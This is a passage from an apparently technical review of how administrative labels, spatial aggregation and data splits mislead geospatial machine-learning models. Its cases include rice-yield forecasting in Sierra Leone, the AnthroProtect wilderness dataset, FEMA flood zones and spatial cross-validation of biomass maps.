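Some official statistics contain the label the model is meant to predict. Using them as inputs causes target leakage, which occurs when an input includes the label, a near-copy of it, or information that would not be available at prediction time. Leakage is easy to miss when the inputs and the label come from the same statistical database under different names.

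Fofanah (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?*, describes a case from his own work on Sierra Leone, which used annual figures for 2000 to 2024 from FAOSTAT, the database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. An early version of his model reached an R² of 0.96, but one of its inputs was a "cereals" aggregate for the same year. Rice makes up 87 to 93% of the country's cereal production, so this aggregate had a correlation of 0.998 with the rice yield the model was predicting. A forecaster would not have the aggregate before the harvest.

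The early version also used same-year figures for other crops. It split the years at random, so averages over several years carried information from test years into the training data. Fofanah removed all these flaws together, so his results do not show how much each one contributed to the 0.96.

In the corrected version, the models used only crop statistics from previous years and forecast each year from 2018 to 2024 in turn. Their typical errors (RMSE) were 469 to 536 kg per hectare. Using the previous year's yield as the forecast gave an error of 428. Models that used rainfall and temperature instead of crop statistics had errors of 284 to 384. Adding the crop statistics to the weather data made every model worse, probably because there were far too few years of data for so many inputs.

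When yields changed direction, the best weather model made its largest gains over a baseline that repeats the previous yield. In 2023, its error was 33 kg per hectare, compared with 601 for the baseline. It missed the collapse of 2018, predicting 1,391 kg per hectare when the yield fell to 786. Fofanah attributes that collapse to disruption after the Ebola epidemic, poorer access to fertiliser and a smaller harvested area, none of which appears in weather data.

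The test covers only seven years, and the labels are uncertain. Only 14 of the 25 rice yields are official national figures. The values for 2022 to 2024, three of the seven test years, are FAO estimates, so the small error in 2023 means the prediction was close to an estimate, not to a measured harvest. Fofanah notes that FAO's procedures for filling gaps also make the series smoother, a label artefact that a model can exploit.

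### From regional averages to places inside them

A model trained on regional figures is often used to make predictions for individual fields or villages. These predictions can be wrong even if the regional figures are accurate and the model predicts them well. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a relationship between regional averages also holds for the places or people inside the regions.

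Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, gives an identity that goes back to the sociologist W. S. Robinson's work in 1950. Let X be an input and Y an outcome, measured for every field. Let η_X² and η_Y² be the shares of their variance that lie between regions, ρ_B the correlation of the regional averages, and ρ_W the correlation within regions. The correlation across all fields is then

ρ = η_X η_Y ρ_B + √((1 − η_X²)(1 − η_Y²)) ρ_W

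Suppose 10% of each variable's variance lies between regions, the regional averages have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation within regions is 0.1. The correlation across all fields is then only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The correlation between regional averages can also have the opposite sign from the correlation within regions. Irrigated fields might yield more than neighbouring unirrigated fields in every county, while the counties that irrigate most are the driest and have the lowest average yields. A model trained on county averages could then learn to associate irrigation with low yields. In one of Huang's simulated examples, the correlation is +0.63 within zones and −1.00 between their averages.

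Ma and colleagues could test county-trained models on individual fields because they had yields recorded by harvesting machines on tens of thousands of fields. Random forests trained on county corn yields reached a field-level R² of 0.24 with embeddings and 0.37 with conventional inputs. For winter wheat, the scores were −0.18 and 0.20. The embeddings had predicted wheat better than the conventional inputs on the county data, so a developer choosing by county scores would have picked the worse model for fields.

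Averaging embeddings over a county may dilute the information about individual fields. In an extreme case, *AlphaEarth Satellite Embeddings for Modelling Climate Sensitive Diseases Towards Global Health Resilience* (2026) modelled a measure of child nutrition in 35 countries using the same embedding for every child in a country. The model already had each child's country as an input, so the embeddings added nothing and R² stayed at 0.036. In two other studies, local embeddings raised R² from 0.201 to 0.245 for malaria in Nigeria and from 0.157 to 0.206 for respiratory infections in 11 countries.

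### How the choice of units changes results

Regional averages also depend on where the boundaries run. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Results can change when the units become larger, or when someone redraws the boundaries but keeps the number of units the same.

Huang simulated two variables with a correlation of 0.35 on a fine grid and grouped 400 small areas into 20 connected zones. With compact zones, the correlation of the zone averages was 0.66. He could get correlations from −0.95 to +1.00 by searching for boundaries that produced extreme results.

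Official boundaries are rarely the result of such a search, so these extremes are a worst case. Huang also derives a limit on the change. If a and b are the shares of the two variances that lie inside zones, and s = √((1 − a)(1 − b)), then

|ρ_B − ρ| ≤ (|ρ|(1 − s) + √(ab)) / s

If 10% of each variable's variance lies within zones, a true correlation of 0.35 can appear as anything from 0.20 to 0.50. If half of it does, the formula allows any value. Averages over small, uniform districts are therefore much safer to interpret than averages over large, mixed ones.

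Larger units can also change the slope of a relationship in a predictable direction. In *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026) studied how well night lights predict official local GDP or income in Brazil, Italy, the United States, Indonesia and Kenya. They estimated the elasticity, the percentage difference in economic activity that goes with 1% more light.

Suppose that, among single map cells, 1% more light goes with 0.7% more output. If two districts have the same mix of cells but one is twice as large, it has twice the light and twice the output, so comparing them gives an elasticity of 1 whatever the relationship among cells. The more the units differ in size, the closer the estimate moves to 1. In the smallest official units of the five countries, 1% more total light went with about 0.5 to 0.8% more lit cells, so much of the difference in light came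 from size.

Most of this effect disappeared in the researchers' simulations when they used light and output per square kilometre and included each unit's area as an input. Even with these corrections, the estimated elasticity was closer to 1 for Indonesia's 34 provinces than for its 487 districts and cities. A formula fitted to provinces would therefore exaggerate the economic differences between bright and dark districts.

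## Legal designations used as labels

A legal designation records a decision, whereas crop yields and household surveys record measurements, even if only as averages over a large area. When a government declares a nature reserve, the land's label changes at once, although the land itself stays the same. The decision depends partly on how natural the land is, but also on its price and competing demands for it. A model trained to recognise reserves can therefore score well by learning where governments tend to put them.

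### AnthroProtect

*Exploring Wilderness Characteristics Using Explainable Machine Learning in Satellite Imagery* (Stomberg, Stone and colleagues, 2022) introduces AnthroProtect, a dataset for studying what natural land looks like from above. Its 23,919 satellite images show places in Norway, Sweden and Finland at the two extremes of human influence.

Only the natural class is based on a legal designation. Its 7,003 images show strict nature reserves, wilderness areas and national parks of at least 50 km² from the World Database on Protected Areas. These are the most strictly protected categories (Ia, Ib and II) of the International Union for Conservation of Nature. The "anthropogenic" class has 16,916 images and is based on built-up and agricultural land in CORINE, a European land-cover map. The researchers filled small gaps in this land, removed small patches, added a 1 km buffer and again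 kept only areas of at least 50 km².

Each image covers a square of 2.56 by 2.56 km, in ten spectral bands that the Sentinel-2 satellites recorded in summer 2020. The land cover of the two classes differs greatly:

| Land cover | Natural class | Anthropogenic class |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 34.6% | 50.8% |
| Shrubs and low vegetation | 27.1% | 3.7% |
| Open land with little or no vegetation | 16.9% | 0.3% |
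| Wetlands | 14.6% | 1.1% |
| Lakes and rivers | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Farmland | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Urban areas | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Other | 3.0% | 1.1% |

Stomberg and colleagues trained a neural network to score each image from 0 (anthropogenic) to 1 (natural). They assigned whole clusters of neighbouring images to the training, validation or test set, so that few test images lay close to training images. The network misclassified 6 of the 2,404 test images, an accuracy of 99.7%, compared with 71% for calling every image anthropogenic.

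This accuracy is weak evidence that the network can measure naturalness. The dataset leaves out most of the land between the extremes, and farmland appears in only one class. Any rule that separates large reserves from farming districts will do well on the test images, whether it relies on human influence, land cover or the location of reserves.

### What the explanation methods highlighted

Stomberg and colleagues tested what the network relied on by switching off groups of similar values inside it and measuring how the score changed. Wetlands pushed the score towards "natural", while villages, fields and logged areas pushed it towards "anthropogenic". Water had little effect, and the network did not distinguish a hydroelectric reservoir from a natural lake.

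In a follow-up, *Recognizing protected and anthropogenic patterns in landscapes using interpretable machine learning*, Stomberg, Leonhardt and colleagues (2023) applied other explanation methods to a similar network and report that the results largely reflect the land cover of the two classes. Wetlands and open land, which are common in reserves and rare in the other class, almost always counted as evidence of protection. Forest and shrubland, which occur in both classes, could count either way.

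Emam, Farag and Roscher (2023), in *Confident Naturalness Explanation (CNE)*, measured the importance of each land-cover type. They trained one network to map land cover and then fitted a logistic regression that predicts an image's class from the area of each type. The score of land-cover type c is

CNE_c = max(α_c, 0) / u_c

where α_c is its weight in the regression and u_c is the network's uncertainty in mapping it. After rescaling to a range from 0 to 1, moors and heathland scored 1.00, peat bogs 0.81, bare rock 0.65, broad-leaved forest 0.61, coniferous forest 0.44 and water bodies 0.18. The weights describe how reserves differ from farming and urban districts. Moors could therefore rank highly simply because governments often protect moors, even if unprotected moors are just as natural.

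In *Leveraging Activation Maximization and Generative Adversarial Training to Recognize and Explain Patterns*, Emam, Stomberg and Roscher (2023) trained two generators to alter an image slightly, one to raise a classifier's score and the other to lower it. The largest differences between the two versions were mainly in wetlands and bare land. They suggest that wetlands are a sign of naturalness partly because waterlogged ground is hard to reach. Their classifier used only red, green and blue light and still reached a test accuracy of 99.3%.

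Emam and Roscher (2025), in *Confidence-Filtered Relevance (CFR)*, trained a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and reached 99%. Shrubland, forest and wetlands were the most relevant to its "natural" predictions. The relevance of the land-cover types correlated with the Human Influence Index at 0.91 for the 30% of images on which the model was most certain, and at 0.60 for all images. Because the index combines population density, land transformation, power infrastructure and access, for example by road, agreement with it cannot show whether a model detects human influence or recognises remote types of land.

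### Where governments put reserves

Conservationists have long suspected that protected areas consist mostly of "rock and ice". In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) tested this in 147 countries. For each country, they fitted a regression that uses elevation, slope, distance to roads and cities, suitability for farming and species richness to predict whether a square kilometre lies in a protected area.

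Steeper land was more likely to be protected in 107 countries and less likely in 25. Land farther from roads was more likely to be protected in 108 countries and less likely in 26. Higher land was more likely to be protected in 88 countries and less likely in 52. Suitability for farming showed no significant overall trend. The researchers also compared categories I and II, from which AnthroProtect takes its natural class, with the less strictly protected categories. The stricter areas tended to be higher, steeper and more remote, but this difference was smaller than the one between protected and unprotected land.

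Norway and Sweden show similar patterns. In Norway, mountains are largely protected but only 5.3% of forests are, according to the European Environment Agency's *terrestrial protected areas*. In an older report, the Norwegian Institute for Nature Research (NINA) found that low-lying forest had too little protection in every region. In Sweden, the shares of protected land are highest in the mountains and in several municipalities near Stockholm, according to the European Environment Agency.

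Most of Finland's protected areas are in the sparsely populated north. About 20% of forests there are protected, compared with 3% in the south, where the European Environment Agency describes most protected areas as small. AnthroProtect's minimum size of 50 km² probably excludes many of these small areas, which would make the natural class even more northern than Finland's protected land as a whole.

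### How siting could become a shortcut

The network receives no elevation data or coordinates, so it could learn the siting of reserves only from what the land looks like. This could happen in four steps:

1. Governments place large, strict reserves mostly on high, remote or northern land.
2. The dataset compares these reserves with farming and urban districts, which are mostly on lower and more fertile ground.
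3. Altitude and latitude are visible in the images, because forest gives way to heath and bare rock where it is colder.
4. The network learns that heath and bare rock indicate the natural class, whether or not people have altered the land.

This rule usually gives the right answer on remote mountains, since few people have built or farmed there. But it would score undisturbed lowland forest too low, and heavily used land that looks like a typical reserve too high.

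Stomberg and colleagues found one error of the second kind. In North Ostrobothnia, Finland, their network marked peat production fields as natural, although people were mining them. The researchers attribute this to a lack of such fields in the training data. The error shows that the network can mistake a type of land for an undisturbed state, but it does not show that the siting of reserves caused this.

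Other results suggest that the network does respond to human influence. Stomberg and colleagues applied it to images of Alvdal, a Norwegian municipality, from 2017 and 2020. Logging cleared many small patches of forest between those years, and the network marked a much larger area as anthropogenic in the later image. Terrain and latitude were the same in both images, so siting cannot explain the change. The network also treated forest planted in rows in North Ostrobothnia as anthropogenic but forest near the remote Letsi power plant in Sweden as natural, although forestry takes place in both areas. The researchers conclude that the network recognises different kinds of management, but the forests may also differ for natural reasons.

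The 2022 paper argues that an interpretable network lets researchers rule out misleading cues that inflate accuracy. This works best for cues that are obviously irrelevant, such as the metal token in the hospital X-rays. Heath and wetlands are harder to judge because they would stand out whether the network had learned naturalness or the locations of reserves.

None of the five studies tested the siting explanation, either by comparing protected and unprotected land on matched terrain or by checking predictions on unprotected land known to be undisturbed. The shortcut is therefore plausible but not demonstrated.

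### A test that would separate the explanations

A direct test would apply the trained network to unprotected land whose condition is known from field surveys or land-use records. The two explanations predict different scores for two of the four kinds of land:

| Unprotected land | Score if the network detects human influence | Score if it has learned siting |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, high or northern | High | High |
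| Disturbed, high or northern | Low | High |
| Undisturbed, low or southern | High | Low |
| Disturbed, low or southern | Low | Low |

Undisturbed lowland forest outside reserves would be especially informative. Swedish field surveys have mapped forests of high conservation value inside and outside protected areas, so candidate sites exist. But the surveyors did not follow a fixed sampling scheme, so their sites may not be representative.

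Researchers could also pair each image of a protected area with one of an unprotected area at a similar elevation, slope and latitude. If the network scored both equally, it might be relying only on terrain, or both places might be equally undisturbed. Researchers would need independent information about human influence to distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of matching variables matters too. *Local biodiversity is higher inside than outside terrestrial protected areas worldwide* adjusts for elevation, slope and suitability for farming, but deliberately leaves out distance to roads, because protection affects where roads are built. In the University of Bonn's *AnthroProtect*, matching on road distance would likewise remove part of the human influence that the network is supposed to detect. The download includes land-cover data for every image, but matching on land cover has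 a similar drawback, since farming and logging change it.

A model that has learned where reserves tend to be sited could still suit an agency looking for land that resembles its existing reserves. But if the agency wants to find natural areas it has overlooked, the model could direct it to more mountains and away from the lowland forests that have the least protection.

### Regulatory flood zones

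The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes flood maps that legally designate the 100-year floodplain, the land with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year. Local governments use these maps in planning. Unlike flood claims, the mapped zones can include empty fields, but they are based on hydrological estimates and administrative decisions about where to map, not on records of past floods.

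A flood-zone boundary divides a continuous risk into two classes. Land with an annual flood risk of 1.1% falls inside the zone and land with a risk of 0.9% falls outside, although little in a model's inputs would distinguish them. *New insights into US flood vulnerability revealed from flood insurance big data* notes that short streamflow records make the boundary hard to place and that climate change and altered rivers are shifting the true risk. The flood maps also often miss floods from small streams and intense local rain.

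Many places have no floodplain map. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* found that, of the 3,108 counties in the contiguous United States, 2,330 had available maps as of 2021, 715 had none and 63 had incomplete ones. Mapping costs $5,000 to $10,000 per mile of stream, and populous or frequently flooded areas tend to be mapped first. About 90% of the population lives in a community with a map, but only 63% of the land area is mapped.

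These gaps could enter a model's labels if, for example, a developer treated all land without an official flood zone as safe. Suppose that 10% of the land in both mapped and unmapped counties is truly in the floodplain, and that 63% of all land is mapped. A model whose only input is whether a county has a map would then have an AUROC of about 0.70 against these labels and 0.50 against the true floodplain. A real model could approximate that input from any variable that distinguishes rural from populous counties.

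Training only on mapped counties avoids that error, but the zones in those counties still omit many small streams. The model could learn to predict that land beside small streams is safe, and tests against other official zones would count those predictions as correct.

The regulatory boundary can also change the landscape. The insurance study reports that development tends to cluster just outside the regulated zone. A model that uses land cover could therefore locate part of the boundary from the buildings that the regulation pushed there, even though those buildings are weak evidence of where water flows.

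Flood maps made without the official floodplain boundary give some idea of how much it omits. *Managed retreat through voluntary buyouts of flood-prone properties* cites an estimate that about 41 million Americans live in the 100-year floodplain, compared with about 13 million according to FEMA's maps. The higher figure comes from a simulation that covers river catchments of all sizes and floods caused directly by rain. The simulation suggests that many places labelled safe are not, but its results are also predictions, so they cannot serve as reference data.

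Researchers have also tried to fill the gaps using terrain. Samela, Manfreda and Troy (2017), in *Dataset of 100-year flood susceptibility maps for the continental U.S*, used a linear classifier to map flood-prone land across the country at 90-metre resolution. A model is less able to recognise populous counties from terrain than from land cover. But if the official zones served as training labels, terrain inputs would not correct for missing small streams, because the size of a stream's catchment can be calculated from the terrain. Checking for that error would require observed flood extents along small streams, including streams in counties that FEMA has not mapped.

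## Testing on held-out regions and held-out label sources

Developers often lack reference data, such as observed flood extents or complete landslide inventories, but they can still make a test harder by choosing which administrative labels to hold out. Depending on that choice, a lower score can show that a model relies on nearby training locations, on conditions in one region or on one authority's labelling practices.

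### Ways to divide the labels

For a cross-validation, developers can form the groups of places that they hold out in several ways:

- For a random split, they shuffle the places and deal them into, say, ten groups. A score below the one on the training data shows that the model has partly memorised individual places.
- For spatial blocks, they lay a grid over the map or cluster the places by their coordinates, then hold out whole blocks. A drop from the random score answers whether the model did well because it had training places close by.
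- For a buffer, they test one place at a time and first delete every training place within a chosen distance of it. Repeating this with larger distances shows how far from the nearest label the model still works.
- They can hold out whole administrative units, such as all the villages in a district. A drop answers whether the map would be worse in a district that supplied no labels.
- They can hold out a label source, which means every label from one agency or one province's register. A drop answers whether the predictions fit less well when someone else keeps the records.

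*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) points out that blocks alone leave some test places right beside training places, across a block's edge. It adds that developers usually set a buffer's width without considering how much of the surroundings a model uses. If an image model takes in a 2 km window around each place, the windows of a test place and a training place 1 km apart still overlap. In simulations with random forests, *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) found the best estimates when it held out groups of neighbouring observations with buffers around them.

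### How nearby labels raise the score

Much of the current concern about random splits goes back to a study of forest biomass in central Africa by Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They used inventories of 11.8 million trees from 113 logging concessions, averaged the inventory plots over one-kilometre squares, and trained a random forest on 28,225 of these squares. The model's inputs were nine satellite measures of vegetation and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

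Under random ten-fold cross-validation, the model reached an R² of 0.53 with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. The researchers then grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, because biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 km. With whole clusters held out, R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, only slightly better than the 82 tonnes per hectare from predicting the average of the training squares everywhere.

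The model's R² was about 0.50 without a buffer between training and test squares. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to almost zero beyond 100 km. A random forest given only each square's coordinates did about as well at every distance. The researchers could also predict a square's coordinates from the satellite and environmental inputs, with a typical error of about 25 km. The model could therefore infer roughly where a square was and base its biomass prediction on neighbouring squares.

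Modellers often check a model's errors for spatial patterns, but that check would have missed this. Ploton and colleagues found none in the errors from random cross-validation, because the model had fitted the spatial pattern in the data.

According to *Limitations of machine learning in a spatial context*, a model whose inputs reveal location can reproduce any spatial pattern in its training data, even one unrelated to those inputs. These patterns include label artefacts. If one district's office leaves many events unrecorded, a flexible model can learn to predict few events there without any input that describes the office.

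In *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022) tested whether convolutional neural networks have the same problem. Their network mapped tree species in drone images of 47 sites, each 100 by 100 metres, in Germany's Black Forest. The images show details as small as about one centimetre, so a network might learn the shapes of crowns and branches, which should help at any site.

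The researchers cut the images into tiles about 2.6 metres wide and trained the network on 80% of the tiles from 10, 25 or 40 sites. They tested each network on the remaining tiles from those sites and on tiles from seven sites it had never seen. The score was F1, which combines the share of a species' predicted area that is correct with the share of its true area that the network finds. Scores at the training sites overstated performance at new sites by 27.9% with 10 training sites, 17.7% with 25 and 14.6% with 40. Flipping the training images or varying their brightness did not significantly reduce the gap. Tiles less than 20 metres apart were especially similar, and some showed parts of the same tree.

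Recent studies have found that random splits often make models look more accurate than they are, though by varying amounts. In *Choosing blocks for spatial cross-validation*, Stock (2025) created 1,426 artificial datasets that imitate the mapping of chlorophyll in the Baltic Sea. Since he knew the artificial values everywhere, he could calculate each model's true error. Random ten-fold cross-validation underestimated it by 5 to 54%, depending on the model and the error measure. When he held out spatial blocks instead, their size mattered far more than their shape or number. Holding out whole subbasins of the sea worked best overall, although large blocks sometimes overestimated the error.

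Three further results concern urban maps, wheat and satellite images from different parts of the world:

- *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for urban prediction, found higher scores under random splits for most tasks and models. The gain was largest for densely sampled targets such as population and surface temperature, and smaller for coarse ones such as economic output.
- In *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026), a detector of wheat heads scored 80.0 on randomly chosen validation images but 61.5 on a separate test set. When the researchers kept similar images together in the split, the scores were 70.0 and 62.5. The detector hardly improved, but the validation score became a better forecast of the test score.
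- Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, tested recent training methods intended to help models transfer to new conditions. These methods performed similarly to one another, and weakly, across geographic regions.

Random splits can also lead developers to choose the wrong inputs. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) recounts an experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which location variables dominated a random forest's importance ranking. Selecting inputs with spatial blocks instead eliminated those variables because they made predictions worse.

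Cross-validation with spatial blocks can still lead to the wrong choice of model. Stock compared a simple linear model, a random forest and a random forest that also received coordinates. Random cross-validation led to wrongly choosing the version with coordinates in over 99% of the datasets. Holding out subbasins worked best, but it still led to the same wrong choice in over 50% of the datasets under one error measure and over 80% under another.

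### The dispute over map accuracy

A lower score on held-out blocks may mean that the random score was inflated, or that the blocks made the task harder than the map's real use. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, object to spatial cross-validation for the second reason. They define a map's accuracy as a property of the whole mapped area. If the map has N cells, with prediction ŷ_i and true value y_i in cell i, its typical error is

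RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (ŷ_i − y_i)²]

Researchers can't measure every cell, but they can draw a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, positive chance of selection. If they measure n cells chosen purely at random, the same formula with n in place of N estimates the map's error. Some test cells may lie next to training cells, but so do some of the other cells on the map. The estimate therefore needs no correction for spatial autocorrelation.

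Wadoux and colleagues compared the methods by treating an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They repeatedly drew 500 training cells, trained a random forest and compared each method's estimate of the model's error with the true error over the whole area. A separate probability sample gave unbiased estimates. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training cells were spread over the area but too optimistic when they were clustered. Cross-validation with spatial clusters or buffers overestimated the error in every case. The researchers conclude that spatial cross-validation has no theoretical basis as a measure of map accuracy.

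Kattenborn and colleagues reply that evaluating a map differs from evaluating how well a method works on new images. They accept a probability sample of the mapped area for evaluating a map, but want training and test data to be as independent as possible for evaluating a method, because it will be used in places unlike those it was trained on. The 2026 study of farm machinery makes the same distinction and states that it measures transfer to an unseen site. Rolf likewise concludes that spatial cross-validation can indicate how well a model generalises but usually does not give a statistically valid estimate of a map's accuracy.

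Wadoux and colleagues doubt that this distinction excuses the earlier work. They argue that Ploton and colleagues did assess a map, because they reported its overall error, and that nobody has clearly defined what validating a "mapping model" means. But the inventories from the logging concessions were clustered, with large unsampled areas between them. Wadoux and colleagues also found in their own experiment that random cross-validation is too optimistic for samples like these. The 0.53 is therefore probably too high for the whole map, while the 0.14 may be too low for forests close to the concessions.

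Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, propose matching the test to how the map will be used. Their method measures the distance from each map cell to its nearest label, then forms test groups so that the distances from test places to their nearest training places have a similar distribution. The groups resemble a random split when labels are evenly spread and spatial blocks when labels are clustered. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) argued for an earlier version of this approach.

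Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with four arrangements of training locations. Their method gave reliable estimates when labels were evenly spread, missing from some areas, or clustered. In the fourth arrangement, the model had to predict a separate region, and every form of cross-validation overestimated its performance. They therefore recommend limiting both the map and its score to places whose inputs resemble the training data. They agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate.

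This dispute is about which places to test, and both sides assume the test labels are right. With administrative labels, even a probability sample helps only if someone measures the intended signal at the sampled places. In the road example from the first section, a model that ranks places no better than chance on the intended signal would still score an AUROC of about 0.70 on a random sample of places labeled from the register.

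### Why a held-out region can share the artefact

The recording formula shows what a test in a new region can detect. Without false records, it reads as follows for a region r:

P(L=1|X,r) = P(Y=1|X,r) × P(recorded|Y=1,X,r)

A model trained on other regions learns how the inputs there relate to both the occurrence of events and their recording. Its predictions can fail in the held-out region if either relationship is different. If both are the same, the predictions still fit the labels, however much the model relies on patterns in recording.

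Holding out regions can therefore expose an artefact that varies between regions. In the Austrian experiment's artificial landscape, the researchers deleted 80% of the landslides in some municipalities, and scores under spatial cross-validation fell noticeably. The model had learned a pattern from one mixture of complete and depleted municipalities that did not fit the other mixtures.

Throughout South Tyrol, whether a landslide enters the register depends on the damage it causes. The AUROC of the conventional model in *The necessity to consider the landslide data origin* fell by only 0.01 on held-out areas there. A held-out valley has the same shortage of records far from roads as the training valleys, so a model that has learned this shortage predicts the valley's recorded landslides well.

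Suppose a developer applies the trained road-distance model to a second region with the same numbers of places near and far from roads as the first, the same event rate of 10% and the same recording rates of 80% near roads and 10% elsewhere. Its register also lists 800 events near roads and 100 far from them, so the AUROC is again 0.70, although the model still cannot rank places by their true risk. The result would be the same if the second region were 500 km farther away or the buffer were wider.

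The score can even rise in the new region. If only a fifth of its 20,000 places were near roads, the register would list 320 events near roads and 160 far from them, and the AUROC would be 0.74. This would only show that people report landslides in the same way in both regions, though a developer might take it as evidence that roads cause landslides in both.

Conversely, a drop in performance does not prove that the labels contain an artefact, because the new region may have different rock or inputs outside the range of the training data. When the Sri Lankan researchers held out whole districts, recall fell by 4.1 points, which may reflect the loss of nearby training divisions or real differences between districts. The fall is weak evidence about whether the asset index favours urban possessions, because the same census and index supplied the labels in every district.

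Stock argues that separating training and test locations is necessary but not sufficient, because a dataset may contain biases and shortcuts that are not spatial. For administrative labels, a stable score under spatial cross-validation is good evidence that the model can predict the same authority's records elsewhere, but it does not test whether those records represent the intended signal.

### Leaving out a label source

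A developer who suspects the recording process can change who supplies the test labels. The pneumonia classifier in the first section failed in this kind of test, on scans from new hospitals. For maps, the clearest version uses an area that two sources both cover:

1. Set aside an area where both sources have labels.
2. Train the model on the first source's labels from other areas.
3. Predict the area that was set aside.
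4. Score these predictions against the first source's labels, then against the second's.

Scoring the same predictions against two label sources for the same area keeps the terrain and inputs fixed, so any difference in the score comes from the labels. If the sources cover separate areas, as Austria's landslide inventories largely do, holding one out also changes the terrain.

The table shows this test for the road example with steepness added. The models are still trained on labels from the original register. Each row gives their AUROCs against a different set of test labels, assuming the same mix of places in every row.

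| Test labels | Events recorded near roads | Events recorded far from roads | Road distance | Steepness | Both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same register, new region | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Second source, weaker road bias | 60% | 30% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Second source, no road bias | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| True events | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The source without a road bias misses a fifth of all events, but testing against it gives the same scores, to two decimals, as testing against the true events. A second source can therefore be useful even if it is incomplete, as long as its gaps are not correlated with the model's inputs.

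The source with a weaker road bias is a less reliable test. The score of the model with both inputs falls from 0.77 to 0.65, which should make a developer suspicious. But this model still scores higher than the steepness model, which gets 0.63, even though it is worse at predicting true events, so a developer who chose the model with the higher score on this source would choose the wrong one.

If both sources have the same recording practice, the test does not even give a warning. A second register that also depends on damage reports would repeat the first row of the table. Wealth surveys from two countries can have the same problem if both indices give large weights to urban possessions. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) note in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* that remote-sensing datasets often reflect where labels were convenient to collect. Different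 organisations may find the same places convenient, so the gaps in their datasets are not necessarily independent.

A drop in score can also have a harmless cause. One agency may list only shallow landslides while another includes deep ones, or the two may have compiled their lists in different years. *Application of training data affects success in broad-scale local climate zone mapping* warns that experts contributing to a shared collection of urban climate labels probably label places inconsistently. A model trained on one expert's labels could then score poorly on another's without relying on a shortcut. Before the test, developers need to compare the sources' definitions and dates and find out how each place came to have a label.

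The difference in score also can't be used to tell which source is closer to the truth. Omar and Ugaas could interpret their landslide results more easily because they trained models on simulated reports and tested them on near-complete inventories. In South Tyrol, landslides mapped from laser scans of a few remote valleys would make a better test than another province's damage register, although the scans also miss some landslides on farmland.

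## Simple baselines, subgroup scores and comparisons at borders

A second label source can take years to arrange, but developers can run several quicker checks first. They can withhold the intended signal from a model and see how well it scores, or they can score the model separately on different groups of places. With reference data for a few hundred places, they can also check whether the model's errors are related to how the labels were recorded and whether its predictions jump at an administrative border.

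### Baselines without the intended signal

A signal-free baseline is a model whose inputs contain no direct measurement of the intended signal. The developer trains it on the same labels as the full model, tests it on the same places and compares the scores.

| Inputs of the baseline | What it predicts | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | A value typical of nearby training places | The labels vary smoothly across the map |
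| Region identity | The region's average training label | Lasting differences between regions, or between their offices, dominate |
| Settlement type | The average label of towns or of the countryside | The urban-rural contrast dominates |
| Recording variables, such as distance to a road or office | A curve fitted to those variables | The labels follow the recording process, or the variables affect the events themselves |

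The average-yield forecasts for crops and the urban-status predictions for wealth maps were baselines of this kind. If S₀ is the score of a model with no information (0.5 for AUROC, 0 for R²), the share of the full model's skill that a baseline reaches is

share = (S_baseline − S₀) / (S_full − S₀)

In the road example from the first section, the full model had an AUROC of 0.77 against the register and road distance alone had 0.70, so the share is 0.20/0.27, or 74%. Steepness alone had 0.63, a share of 48%. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they do not divide the full model's score between its inputs. The 74% means only that a developer could have obtained most of the score without measuring the terrain.

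A strong baseline weakens the full model's score as evidence that it learned the intended signal, but does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. Suppose landslides happen on steep slopes, and a country's north is steep while its south is flat. A baseline that knows only whether a place is in the north will do almost as well as a model that measures every slope, even though the slope model uses the intended signal.

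Weak baselines can mislead too, especially if they aren't fitted to the labels. Algama and colleagues ranked Sri Lankan divisions from most to least densely populated, assuming that dense places are poorer. The top quarter of this ranking contained only 1.6% of the poorest quarter, while a random quarter would contain 25% on average. A result so far below chance means that denser divisions strongly tend to be richer on the asset index. Fitting the baseline to the labels would have corrected the direction.

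The baseline must also suit the data split. A baseline that uses only region identity cannot make predictions for a region without training labels, so it should be tested only on a split where every region has some. A baseline that uses recording variables can also be tested on held-out regions.

### Satellite images against interpolation

In *A generalizable and accessible approach to machine learning with global satellite imagery*, Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2021) compared an image model with a baseline that used only locations. They took 100,000 satellite images from across the contiguous United States, each covering about one square kilometre, and summarised each by its responses to 8,192 random filters. They then used ridge regressions to predict seven properties of the places from the same 8,192 numbers.

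Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2020, preprint) laid a checkerboard over the country, trained on the black squares and tested on the white ones. The squares ranged from 0.5 to 16 degrees wide, or roughly 40 to 1,400 km, and wider squares put more distance between training and test places. The researchers repeated each test with the board shifted by half a square to the right, upwards and in both directions, because a single placement might give a good result by chance.

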